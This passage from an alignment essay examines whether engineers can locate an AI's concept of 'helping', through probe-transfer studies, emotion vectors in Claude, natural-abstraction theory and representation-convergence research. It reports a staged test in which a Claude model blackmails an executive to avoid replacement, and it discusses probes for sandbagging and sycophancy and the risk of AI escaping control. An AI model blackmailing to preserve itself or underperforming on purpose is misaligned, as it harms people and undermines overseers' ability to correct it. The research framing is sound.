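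Yoo and Skapars found more direct evidence of something shared across settings. They broke the role-play activations into 100 *components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that would help the probe transfer to other settings. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. With 8 to 15 components, depending on the test, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on one of the insider-trading sets and from 0.61 to 0.83 on deliberate underperformance. The role-play examples therefore contained information that was useful in these other settings, but the original probe had given too much weight to other information.

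The search used labelled examples from each setting it was meant to cover. It selected a different set of components for each setting, and only five components appeared in more than one set. Role-play may share one component with insider trading and another with deliberate underperformance, with no component common to all three.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the poor transfer to sycophancy. Its probes for lying and for sycophancy were almost perpendicular when they used the whole activation. When restricted to a smaller set of dimensions that the two had in common, they transferred with a score of 0.83 in one of the Gemma models. The study used identical templates but different facts for the two tasks, which avoids a mismatch in format, but a probe could still learn the template. The same problem could explain why the lie detector in *Rift*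 (2026) transferred perfectly between subjects such as history and geography, since every lie came from the same template.

If a probe for helping failed to transfer to new scenes, engineers would have reason to look for a better probe before concluding that the AI has no general concept of helping. Successful transfer would be convincing only if the new scenes differed from the old ones in wording, format and style.

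### Shared concepts that may not drive behaviour

Some of the best evidence for a shared representation comes from simple relations between words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and causes. They presented each one as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They then looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another.

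The researchers selected heads in two ways. To find heads that cause correct answers, they gave the model a scrambled prompt, inserted a head's activity from an intact prompt, and checked whether the right answer became more likely. They also looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format or language. For each relation, they call the summed activity of the first set of heads a *function vector* and that of the second set a *concept vector*.

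For a single relation, the function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions. The concept vectors grouped mostly by relation, across formats and languages, though they kept some information about the format. In the largest Llama model tested, the 20 best attention heads for function vectors included none of the 20 best for concept vectors.

The difference also appeared when the researchers added the vectors to the model's activations. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, and ended with the word "salty". The function vector for opposites taken from English questions made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely. The one from French questions made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions did the same for an opening bracket. All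 three concept vectors made "sweet" more likely, by 49, 54 and 35 points.

A model can have a shared concept and still rely mainly on other, format-specific parts to produce its answers. Ying and colleagues found a hint of this for truth. Steering a model along most of the directions specific to one setting increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction reduced it. This is weak evidence that models don't use the general direction, because the effects were small and the questions tested only factual knowledge.

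The shared concept may be enough for Byrnes's plan, because a thought assessor only has to read the AI's thoughts. But the concept has to be active when the AI makes plans as well as when it watches films. If the AI plans its day in the office mostly using the concept OFFICE HELP, and the shared concept is only faintly active, helpful plans will get little reward.

### "People help" and "I help"

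A world model can also represent a concept separately depending on who is acting, and this may be the most important division for this plan. Byrnes calls it the *first-person problem*. Engineers can label videos in which Alice deceives Bob, but they want the AI to dislike its own deception. Byrnes would be pleased to hear that an AI dislikes being deceptive, but if it disliked other people being deceptive, he would want it shut down before it escaped control, presumably because it might try to stop them.

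The plan can go wrong for the concept of helping whether or not the AI's concept is fragmented. Suppose the engineers use scenes of people helping one another to find a candidate concept, and give a thought 10 points when that candidate is active.

| Thought | HELP, whoever does it | OTHERS HELP | I HELP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI carries a neighbour's shopping | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The AI threatens a teenager into carrying it | 10 | 10 | 0 |

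If the AI has one concept for help from anyone, it gets as much reward for forcing the teenager to help as for helping. If it represents its own help and other people's help separately, the scenes will probably lead the engineers to OTHERS HELP, and the AI gets no reward for carrying the shopping itself. Only the I HELP concept gives the intended result, and no scene of other people would single it out.

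Byrnes has no firm solution. Engineers might find how the AI represents itself and use that to turn a preference about others into one about its own conduct. Studying human social instincts might also help, since a person whose friends all wear green lipstick may start wanting to wear it too. The remaining option is to let the AI act and label what it does, which frightens Byrnes. The actions could be dangerous, and the labels couldn't distinguish "the AI was dishonest" from "the AI got caught".

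A study by the AI company Anthropic is relevant to whether a concept learned from stories about other people would apply to an AI's own behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each emotion, the model wrote short stories about a character who felt it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The topics were the same for every emotion, so differences between topics should largely cancel. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied over emotionally neutral text.

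The resulting vectors were also active outside the stories, both in ordinary documents that expressed the matching emotion and in messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one test, a user cheerfully reported that a dose of Tylenol had taken away all their pain. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activity of the "terrified" vector in the later layers even though the rest of the message stayed the same, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than to emotional words.

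The vectors also affected what the model did when it was speaking for itself. In a staged test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Representations found in stories about other characters can therefore influence the model's own conduct, which is encouraging for attempts to use films to find a representation of "helping".

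The researchers then collected dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, and made vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vector for the human's anger while the human was talking closely resembled the one for the assistant's anger while the assistant was talking. The two vectors for the anger of whoever wasn't talking also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's.

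Claude therefore seems to represent an emotion in at least two ways, depending on whose turn it is. The two sets of vectors point in different directions, but much the same emotions are close together in each. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the pattern was the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The vectors from the original stories were closer to those for the present speaker.

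Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a representation that tracks one character's emotion all the time, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. It was right 39% to 83% of the time on new examples of the same kinds, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

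If an AI represented helping the way Claude represents emotions, engineers using scenes of other people might find a candidate that means "whoever is acting now is helping". This would be better than OTHERS HELP because it would be active when the AI helped. But it would also be active when a person helped, so the AI would still be rewarded when the threatened teenager helped. A brain-like AI may distinguish more sharply between its own helping and other people's. Claude learned largely from text in which it had to predict every character's words, while a brain-like AI would control some actions and only observe others, so a concept of its own helping would be more useful to it.

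## When two learners must form the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects a brain-like AI to form many of the same concepts as people, because some ways of summarizing the world are far more useful than others. Such an AI might instead divide up the world differently. But if Wentworth is right, an AI that predicts people well will probably have formed many of the concepts that people have words for, and engineers who evoke "helping" in it have good reason to expect a suitable candidate among its concepts.

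### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An *abstraction* is a summary that drops most of the detail in something and keeps what helps to predict other things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves. Wentworth calls an abstraction *natural* if a wide variety of learners would form it. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides his hypothesis into three claims:

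- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything that matters far away.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.
- *Human-compatibility*: people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

Each claim would make the search for "helping" easier in a different way. If abstractability holds, engineers can look for a compact summary instead of a pattern spread over the whole world model. If convergence holds, the AI and its successors will probably all have that summary. If human-compatibility holds, an ordinary word can lead engineers to it. If the first two claims held but human-compatibility failed, different AIs might share a tidy set of concepts that people had no words for.

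Wentworth argues for abstractability on the grounds that noise destroys most information as it travels. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree affect an observer across the field, but the random motion of the air in between hides the effect. Only coarser facts about the tree remain useful for prediction at that distance. A learner that can't store or pass around every molecular detail would do well to keep only those facts.

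*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviews Wentworth's research and draws out a further claim, that natural abstractions are roughly *discrete*. A gear has a speed of rotation and a temperature. A learner could track each of them, or any of infinitely many mixtures, such as 0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature. According to the discreteness claim, most learners settle on speed and temperature themselves. The choice between BENEFIT and THANKS depends on this claim more than on any other, because if it is false, an AI might have only some blend of the two.

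### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth used these ideas to argue that an AI might end up with human values without any special method for aligning it. He starts with a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains everything there is to know about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Similarly, a molecular simulation of people would predict their behavior accurately and contain their values, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to point to those values.

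Real networks seem to do better than the simulation. Some networks trained only to predict have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth took this as evidence that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would also have a simple representation of human values.

Developers would then train the system on feedback about what people want. The feedback would be a flawed guide to human values, but the system might find it easier to use the representation it already had than to learn the flaws. This only works if the feedback is good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced it. Wentworth said that feedback meeting both conditions might not exist. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance if the simple representation existed. With a 70% chance that it exists, the whole path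 would have a 7% to 14% chance of working, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%.

Wentworth later said his essay had explained the claim badly. He thinks the things people care about are likely to be natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for this to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are natural abstractions. The narrower claim suits Byrnes's plan better, since helping is one of the things people care about. Byrnes's engineers would also look for the concept directly instead of hoping that training finds it. But they need more than the existence of some simple representation, because THANKS could be just as simple as BENEFIT.

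### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) show in *Natural Latents* when one learner can be certain that another has its concept. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains those parts with a *latent*, a variable that the learner infers rather than observes. Their latents may be quite different, because models with different internal structures can make identical predictions.

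Alice wants her latent, Λ, to be one that anybody could work out from Bob's, whatever Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell show that two conditions are enough. *Mediation* means that once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, even if the other is missing. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

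Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is one, at least approximately. You can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. When Bob's latent is fixed at any one value, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other, and two independent quantities can do that only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's.

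No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. Bob must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone. He could also have copied X₂, so Alice's latent must follow from X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

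If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other. If only Alice's is natural, Bob's still determines hers but may also contain much other information. So even if the human concept "helping" is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees only that someone could calculate it from the AI's latents, not that the AI has a separate representation of it for engineers to reward.

Wentworth and Lorell also give two intuitive reasons to expect learners to converge on natural latents, which are plausible but not part of the theorem. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a learner with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to use it. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, so it should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input.

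### A thousand flips and ten flips

Suppose X₁ is the first half of a series of coin flips, X₂ is the second half, and the latent is the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads). Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the bias, the first half doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy depends on the number of flips, because for a roughly fair coin, the standard error (typical error) of the bias estimated from n flips is √(0.25/n).

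| Flips | Standard error using all of them | Standard error using half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With 1,000 coin flips, either half gives nearly the same estimate of the coin's bias as the whole, so redundancy nearly holds. With ten flips, the two halves can easily give very different estimates.

The theorem allows for such errors and measures them in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let ε_med be the error in mediation for Bob's latent, and ε_red the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when you can see only one part. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most this much uncertainty about Alice's:

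ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is in effect whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly from cases where the coin is almost fair. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

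The guarantee can disappear when there are few flips. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, each equally likely, and Alice's concept is which kind of coin it is, which is one bit of information. With 1,000 flips, either half identifies the kind almost perfectly. With ten flips, either half leaves about 0.55 bits of uncertainty on average, so the limit is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 bits. This is more than the one bit there was to know, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Bob could remember the first five flips and never form Alice's concept of two kinds of coin.

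If this carries over to human concepts, learners should agree most about things that leave plenty of evidence in different places. A neighbour's general helpfulness may be like the thousand flips, because any few months of the neighbour's behaviour would show it, while the question of whether one awkward favour counted as help may be more like the ten flips.

### Which parts of the world to compare

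The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already argued, using the example of two particles, that the choice of variables can determine which abstractions exist.

Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, each about ten metres from it, with small independent errors. Either position shows which side they are on, and once you know the side, neither position helps to predict the other. The side is therefore a natural latent, or very close to one. But a physicist might instead describe the same pair by their midpoint and the gap between them. If the errors follow identical bell curves, the midpoint and the gap are independent, so they give two learners no shared summary to find.

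Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into patches of space and time. A variable that mixes five patches far apart would be a strange one to use. One critic answered that physicists reasonably describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Wentworth's reply seems convincing for trees and gases, since eyes and cameras receive the world in patches. With "helping", though, someone also has to choose which patches to compare.

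The AI in the earlier example can either mend a leaking roof or paint over the stain on the ceiling. If X₁ and X₂ are two bedrooms under that roof a year later, both will be dry or both will be damp, so they share information about whether someone fixed the leak, which is close to BENEFIT. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the owner's face and words that afternoon, they share information about the owner's gratitude, which is close to THANKS. Both summaries could be natural latents. An engineer can't tell from the word "helping" whether to compare the bedrooms or the signs of the owner's mood, and so can't use the theorem to choose between the candidates.

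COMPLIANCE raises another difficulty because it is a relation between a request and an act. If X₁ is the request and X₂ is the act, neither alone shows whether the two match, so COMPLIANCE fails redundancy. It could still be a natural latent over other variables, such as two witnesses' accounts. Many social concepts depend on relations like this, so the hypothesis looks somewhat stronger when the example is a tree.

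### When one summary contains several concepts

Even if engineers settle on the variables, the mathematics identifies all the information those variables share as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. Suppose the shared information is whether someone benefited and whether they gave thanks. Alice stores these facts as BENEFIT and THANKS. Bob stores BENEFIT and MATCH, where MATCH is "yes" whenever BENEFIT and THANKS have the same answer. Each can work out the other's facts perfectly, so by the theorem their latents are equivalent. But an AI rewarded for MATCH would get as much reward when someone neither benefits nor gives thanks as when they do both.

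It would be odd for a learner to use MATCH, and the discreteness claim is that learners generally don't use such combinations. But Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem supports this claim or shows that many learners will converge. Wentworth broadly agreed that several of the theory's main claims lacked support. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic, so the gaps may exist partly because so few people have tried to fill them.

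More varied experience might separate the concepts. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts if classes of examples differ enough in the concepts they contain, and that it can still identify some of them when this condition is only partly met. If help always earned thanks, no learner would need to separate BENEFIT from THANKS. The two differ in the cases of the nurse with an unconscious patient and the salesman with a broken gadget, so a learner that sees such cases has a reason to separate them. However, a learner may stop at the first summary that works. If a network already predicts smiles well from THANKS, also learning BENEFIT would improve its predictions only a little.

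Charlie Steiner has raised a similar worry, that there may be too many natural abstractions, all much alike, for the idea to help with alignment.

The theory also does not account for how hard it is to compute one learner's latent from another's. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the extreme example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, so in the theorem's terms each determines the other, but nobody can read it. An AI's latents could likewise determine BENEFIT in a way that no simple probe would detect. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and said in 2023 that he was mainly working on this problem.

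Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the older theorems concerned infinite distances, whereas useful concepts work at finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. This criticism is much weaker now, because the 2025 theorem applies to finite systems such as Carol's coin and has explicit limits on error. Engineers would still have to choose a distance, since a favour's effects after an hour may have a different summary from its effects after twenty years.

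### Learners with different experience

People and a brain-like AI will have different data and may have different senses. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so the learners can disagree about everything else they observe. But an AI with cameras and no microphones would make no predictions about anyone's tone of voice, so the theorem wouldn't cover a concept that people infer from faces and voices together.

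Redundancy helps two learners form the same concepts. If either the face or the voice is enough to recognise gratitude, an AI that can only see may still learn to recognise it. Similarly, if Carol's two batches of flips belonged to two people who never saw each other's flips, those people would disagree about whether heads or tails was more common only about 2% of the time.

A learner can also lack a concept because it has never needed it. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of snow but will pick it up from a few examples. Chan, Lang and Jenner attribute to Wentworth the claim that general-purpose learners can acquire any natural abstraction in this way, unless it is too complex for them. On this view, an AI raised entirely among machines might have no concept of comforting, and we could fix this by showing it people comforting one another before evoking the word.

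*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes more cautious claims about what learners share. It defines a concept by its relation to everything an agent has experienced, and examines which structures two agents can reproduce with little communication when their experiences overlap. A single word communicates very little, so it can pick out a concept only if both learners have already formed that concept in similar ways.

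### Words that depend on the speaker's values

Byrnes has a different objection, which would apply even if the AI had seen and heard everything that people do. Wentworth had suggested that most nouns refer to something like clusters in data about the physical world. Byrnes replied that many nouns depend heavily on the person using them. "Contamination", for example, has to be bad. If a little salt improves the chips, nobody says it contaminated them. Whether something is bad from the speaker's point of view depends on their valence, which comes from an algorithm that has been running in their brain for a lifetime. Byrnes doubts that the algorithm's output can be described compactly in terms of the outside world.

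He thinks "flourishing" has the same problem. Someone who says "I like human flourishing" is partly saying "I like the things I like". An AI that tried to maximise flourishing would face situations unlike any that people had shown it. A person could judge those situations by consulting their own valence, but the AI might not be able to work out the answer from past examples.

Byrnes gave other examples that don't involve valence. Calling someone a "guest" compares the situation with familiar ones in which people host and visit. A bowl of soup can also be a health food, a red object or something that is cooling down, depending on what the speaker is paying attention to.

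Wentworth answered that a word's meaning can refer to the speaker's goals without specifying them. A mathematician can write that some change lowers an agent's utility without knowing what the agent wants. "Contamination" could similarly mean, roughly, a change that is bad for the speaker's goals, whatever those are. He expected a good theory of meaning to handle words like "guest" too, by representing what each word implies about its context. But he added that nobody should aim an AI at the definition of human flourishing given by the first version of such a theory.

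Byrnes agreed that a reference to the speaker's values is enough for *understanding* the word, but an AI *maximising* flourishing has to be able to look up those values in detail. Byrnes thought he and Wentworth agreed on this, and they probably did.

Their agreement is awkward for Byrnes's plan, which uses "human flourishing" as its main example. An AI could predict what people say about flourishing very well using a concept that depends on the values of whoever is speaking. When the AI watches films, each speaker supplies those values. If engineers attach reward to the concept and let the AI make its own plans, it is unclear whose values the AI will use.

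"Helping" seems to depend less on the speaker. Someone who disapproves of burglary can still say that the lookout helped the burglar. But the concept then depends on the recipient's goals, which the AI would have to identify correctly for each person it meets. Engineers would also have to decide whether they want the AI to help people with goals like the burglar's.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) also concerns when learners will form the same concepts, but it allows for many concepts at once, some broader than others. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their answers in notebooks, which correspond to latents, and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch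 as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, that material should have its own notebook with both tags, so that a clerk asked about both subjects doesn't fetch it twice.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit, and so is each choice of word within the topic. A visitor who asks about words 1 and 2 therefore needs three bits.

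| How the clerk files the information | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Each word in full, with no shared notebook | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The topic under all three words, and each choice under its own word | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The topic under words 2 and 3 only, and word 1 in full | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

The middle system is as efficient as possible for every question because it tags each shared fact with exactly the words that fact concerns. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close enough to this ideal must hold approximately the same information at corresponding levels. He doesn't think there is one correct way to represent the world, and he hopes to explain what different minds have in common. However, Demski notes that the current mathematics does give a single correct answer when its conditions hold.

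Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers how closely individual concepts match between two systems. If both systems are nearly ideal and the concepts in each apply to clearly different sets of observations, the concepts should match one to one. If only one system has this separation, each of its concepts should match a group of concepts in the other. If neither has it, each concept in one system follows from a small set of concepts in the other. This is close to the many-to-many match that Byrnes expected, except that every concept has a match.

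The separation can fail, as it can with a tree and its branches. A learner can work out a tree's overall shape without looking at any particular branch if the branches are tiny compared with the tree. But if a branch is large, the learner may need to see it to know the tree's shape, and two learners might divide the information between "tree" and "branch" differently. The same could happen with "helping" and "practical help" if most of the help an AI observes is practical.

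BENEFIT and THANKS may be even harder to separate. The theory treats latents as one if they have exactly the same tags, so if two concepts bear on the same observations, it doesn't determine how to divide them. Two learners could match perfectly on these combined latents and still have no counterpart for each other's BENEFIT, as with Alice and Bob's MATCH.

Demski also points out that nearly ideal systems don't always exist, and that the theory counts the effort of fetching notebooks but not of thinking about their contents.

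Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the theory to networks by scoring how efficiently different lists of features organise a text. In artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did worse on GPT-2 Small in a task that required detecting that one of fifty possible words had been repeated. The autoencoder's top features each stood for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and a simpler method with a few coarse features scored better.

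Neither method found useful shared concepts in random passages from the web. Kirchner attributes this to treating each position in the passage as a separate observation, and suggests that grammatical units such as clauses might work better. So here too, the concepts a search finds depend on the choice of variables.

Kirchner didn't test the central prediction, that two efficient systems will contain the same concepts. One way to test it would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their main features agree, both in what they represent and in which parts of the text they apply to.

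## How closely trained networks match human concepts

The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which two learners' concepts must correspond, but it can't establish whether real networks meet them. Researchers have therefore compared trained networks with people and with one another. They usually compare which things each system treats as similar, rather than matching concepts one at a time, because this works even for systems with nothing else in common, such as a person pointing at pictures and a network with thousands of units.

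### Measuring similarity

In an *odd-one-out* task, people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong, leaving the two they find most alike. For a network, researchers record its activation for each picture and find the most similar pair, and the remaining picture counts as the network's choice. In one example from Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), the pictures are a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, and people and networks both choose the cake. In another, they are a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they depend more on features like background colour and texture.

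With more items, researchers can fill in a *similarity matrix*, a table that gives the similarity of every pair. They make one table from people's ratings and another from a network's activations, then correlate the two, usually by rank. A rank correlation of 1 means that both tables put the pairs in the same order.

Researchers often compare two networks by their *nearest neighbours*. For each item, they list the ten most similar items in each network and count how many are on both lists. If three are, the item scores 0.3, and the average over all items is the networks' *alignment*. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

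None of these measures shows where a category ends. Suppose a person and an AI both arrange three scenes along a line, with the same distances between them:

| Scene | Position for both | Helping, for the person | Helping, for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse turns an unconscious patient | 0 | yes | yes |
| A man holds a ladder when his neighbour asks | 1 | yes | yes |
| A clerk retypes a list that nobody will read | 3 | no | yes |

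The two tables match perfectly, with distances of 1, 2 and 3 between pairs, and the clerk is the odd one out in both. But the person's category ends somewhere between 1 and 3, while the AI's extends past 3. If engineers used the AI's category to decide what to reward, they would reward the AI for retyping useless lists.

### Everyday concepts in language models

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for units in three language models that respond to everyday concepts. For "cat", they checked whether each unit's activity could distinguish 400 sentences about cats from 1,000 sentences about other things. They called the units that could *expert neurons*. The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share divided by the number of different experts they have between them. If "cat" had 100 experts and "dog" had 80, with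 60 in common, there would be 120 different experts and the similarity would be 60/120 = 0.5.

Over 1,000 pairs of words, these similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest. People's ratings correlated with one another at 0.84, so there was little room for improvement. When the researchers compared the models' activations for single words instead, the correlation was never above 0.25.

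However, the test sentences all contained the word in question, and Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. Some of the shared experts could therefore respond to words that often appear together, which is a version of the problem with MENTION.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word. The language model LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example of the task and 89% after 24. The researchers also built a similarity matrix from the model's activations for the descriptions. The matrix for 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the one for 120, so further examples hardly changed the arrangement of concepts. Models that did well at the task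 had similar matrices, while those of weaker models varied more.

LLaMA3-70B matched people well but unevenly. Its similarity scores for word pairs correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. On odd-one-out questions about objects, it agreed with people 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may be because the people had seen pictures and the model had only read descriptions.

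This design looks useful for Byrnes's plan because engineers could describe acts of helping without using the word. It may not remove the word completely, since the activations come from just before the model answers and could represent the coming word "moon" as well as the idea of the moon.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on one shared model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like different shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up modeling that world.

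Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. To test this, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's nearest neighbours in vision models with its caption's nearest neighbours in language models. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether that score showed a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

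"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that two networks can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Its example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. Helping is partly like this, since a film can show a man carrying his neighbour's shopping but may not show that the neighbour had asked him not to.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give wider networks higher similarity scores even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. To estimate these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer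 matched their pictures and measured similarity again. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared after they corrected for these effects. The networks still placed the same items close together, but not at matching distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours to some of the overall structure. It too found much less convergence when the networks' distances had to match. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), studies using different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

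Measured alignment also depends on the number of pictures. In a set of about a thousand, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because nothing is closer. In a set of millions, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the set from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, alignment between vision and language hardly changed as the set grew.

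Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions reduced the gap but stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. The differences within categories are discouraging for the choice between BENEFIT and THANKS, which is a fine distinction. Two networks could both separate scenes of kindness from scenes of traffic and still divide the scenes of kindness differently.

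Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer had higher alignment with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think that poor captions hid the trend. With careful human-written captions, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge test and their alignment with vision models was 0.66. It was 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. Alignment between vision and language models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests used sets of 1,024 pictures, so they measure alignment on broad categories and don't contradict the result for fine distinctions.

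How closely a network's representation matches those of other networks seems to depend more on what it learns to predict than on its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data will reach the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data show the same world and the training examples link the same states of that world. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which doesn't fit these conditions well. A small text network with a different training method had an alignment of 0.184 with a vision model, compared with 0.154 for a language model 660 times larger. A brain-like AI might therefore match other learners better or worse than today's language models, depending on its learning algorithm.

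### Convergence in small world models

Some networks are closer to the world model in Byrnes's plan because they predict what will happen after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks like this on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and pushing an object into place. The predictors all had the same design but received input from different vision networks. With three types of vision network, all based on the transformer design that most language models use, the predictors mostly grew more alike during training. The predictor that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different.

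Poor performance could explain this mismatch in some tasks, but probably not in the maze. The ResNet version reached its goal 76% of the time, while three versions that closely matched the reference model succeeded 72% to 74% of the time. Two systems can apparently be about equally good at a task and still represent it differently.

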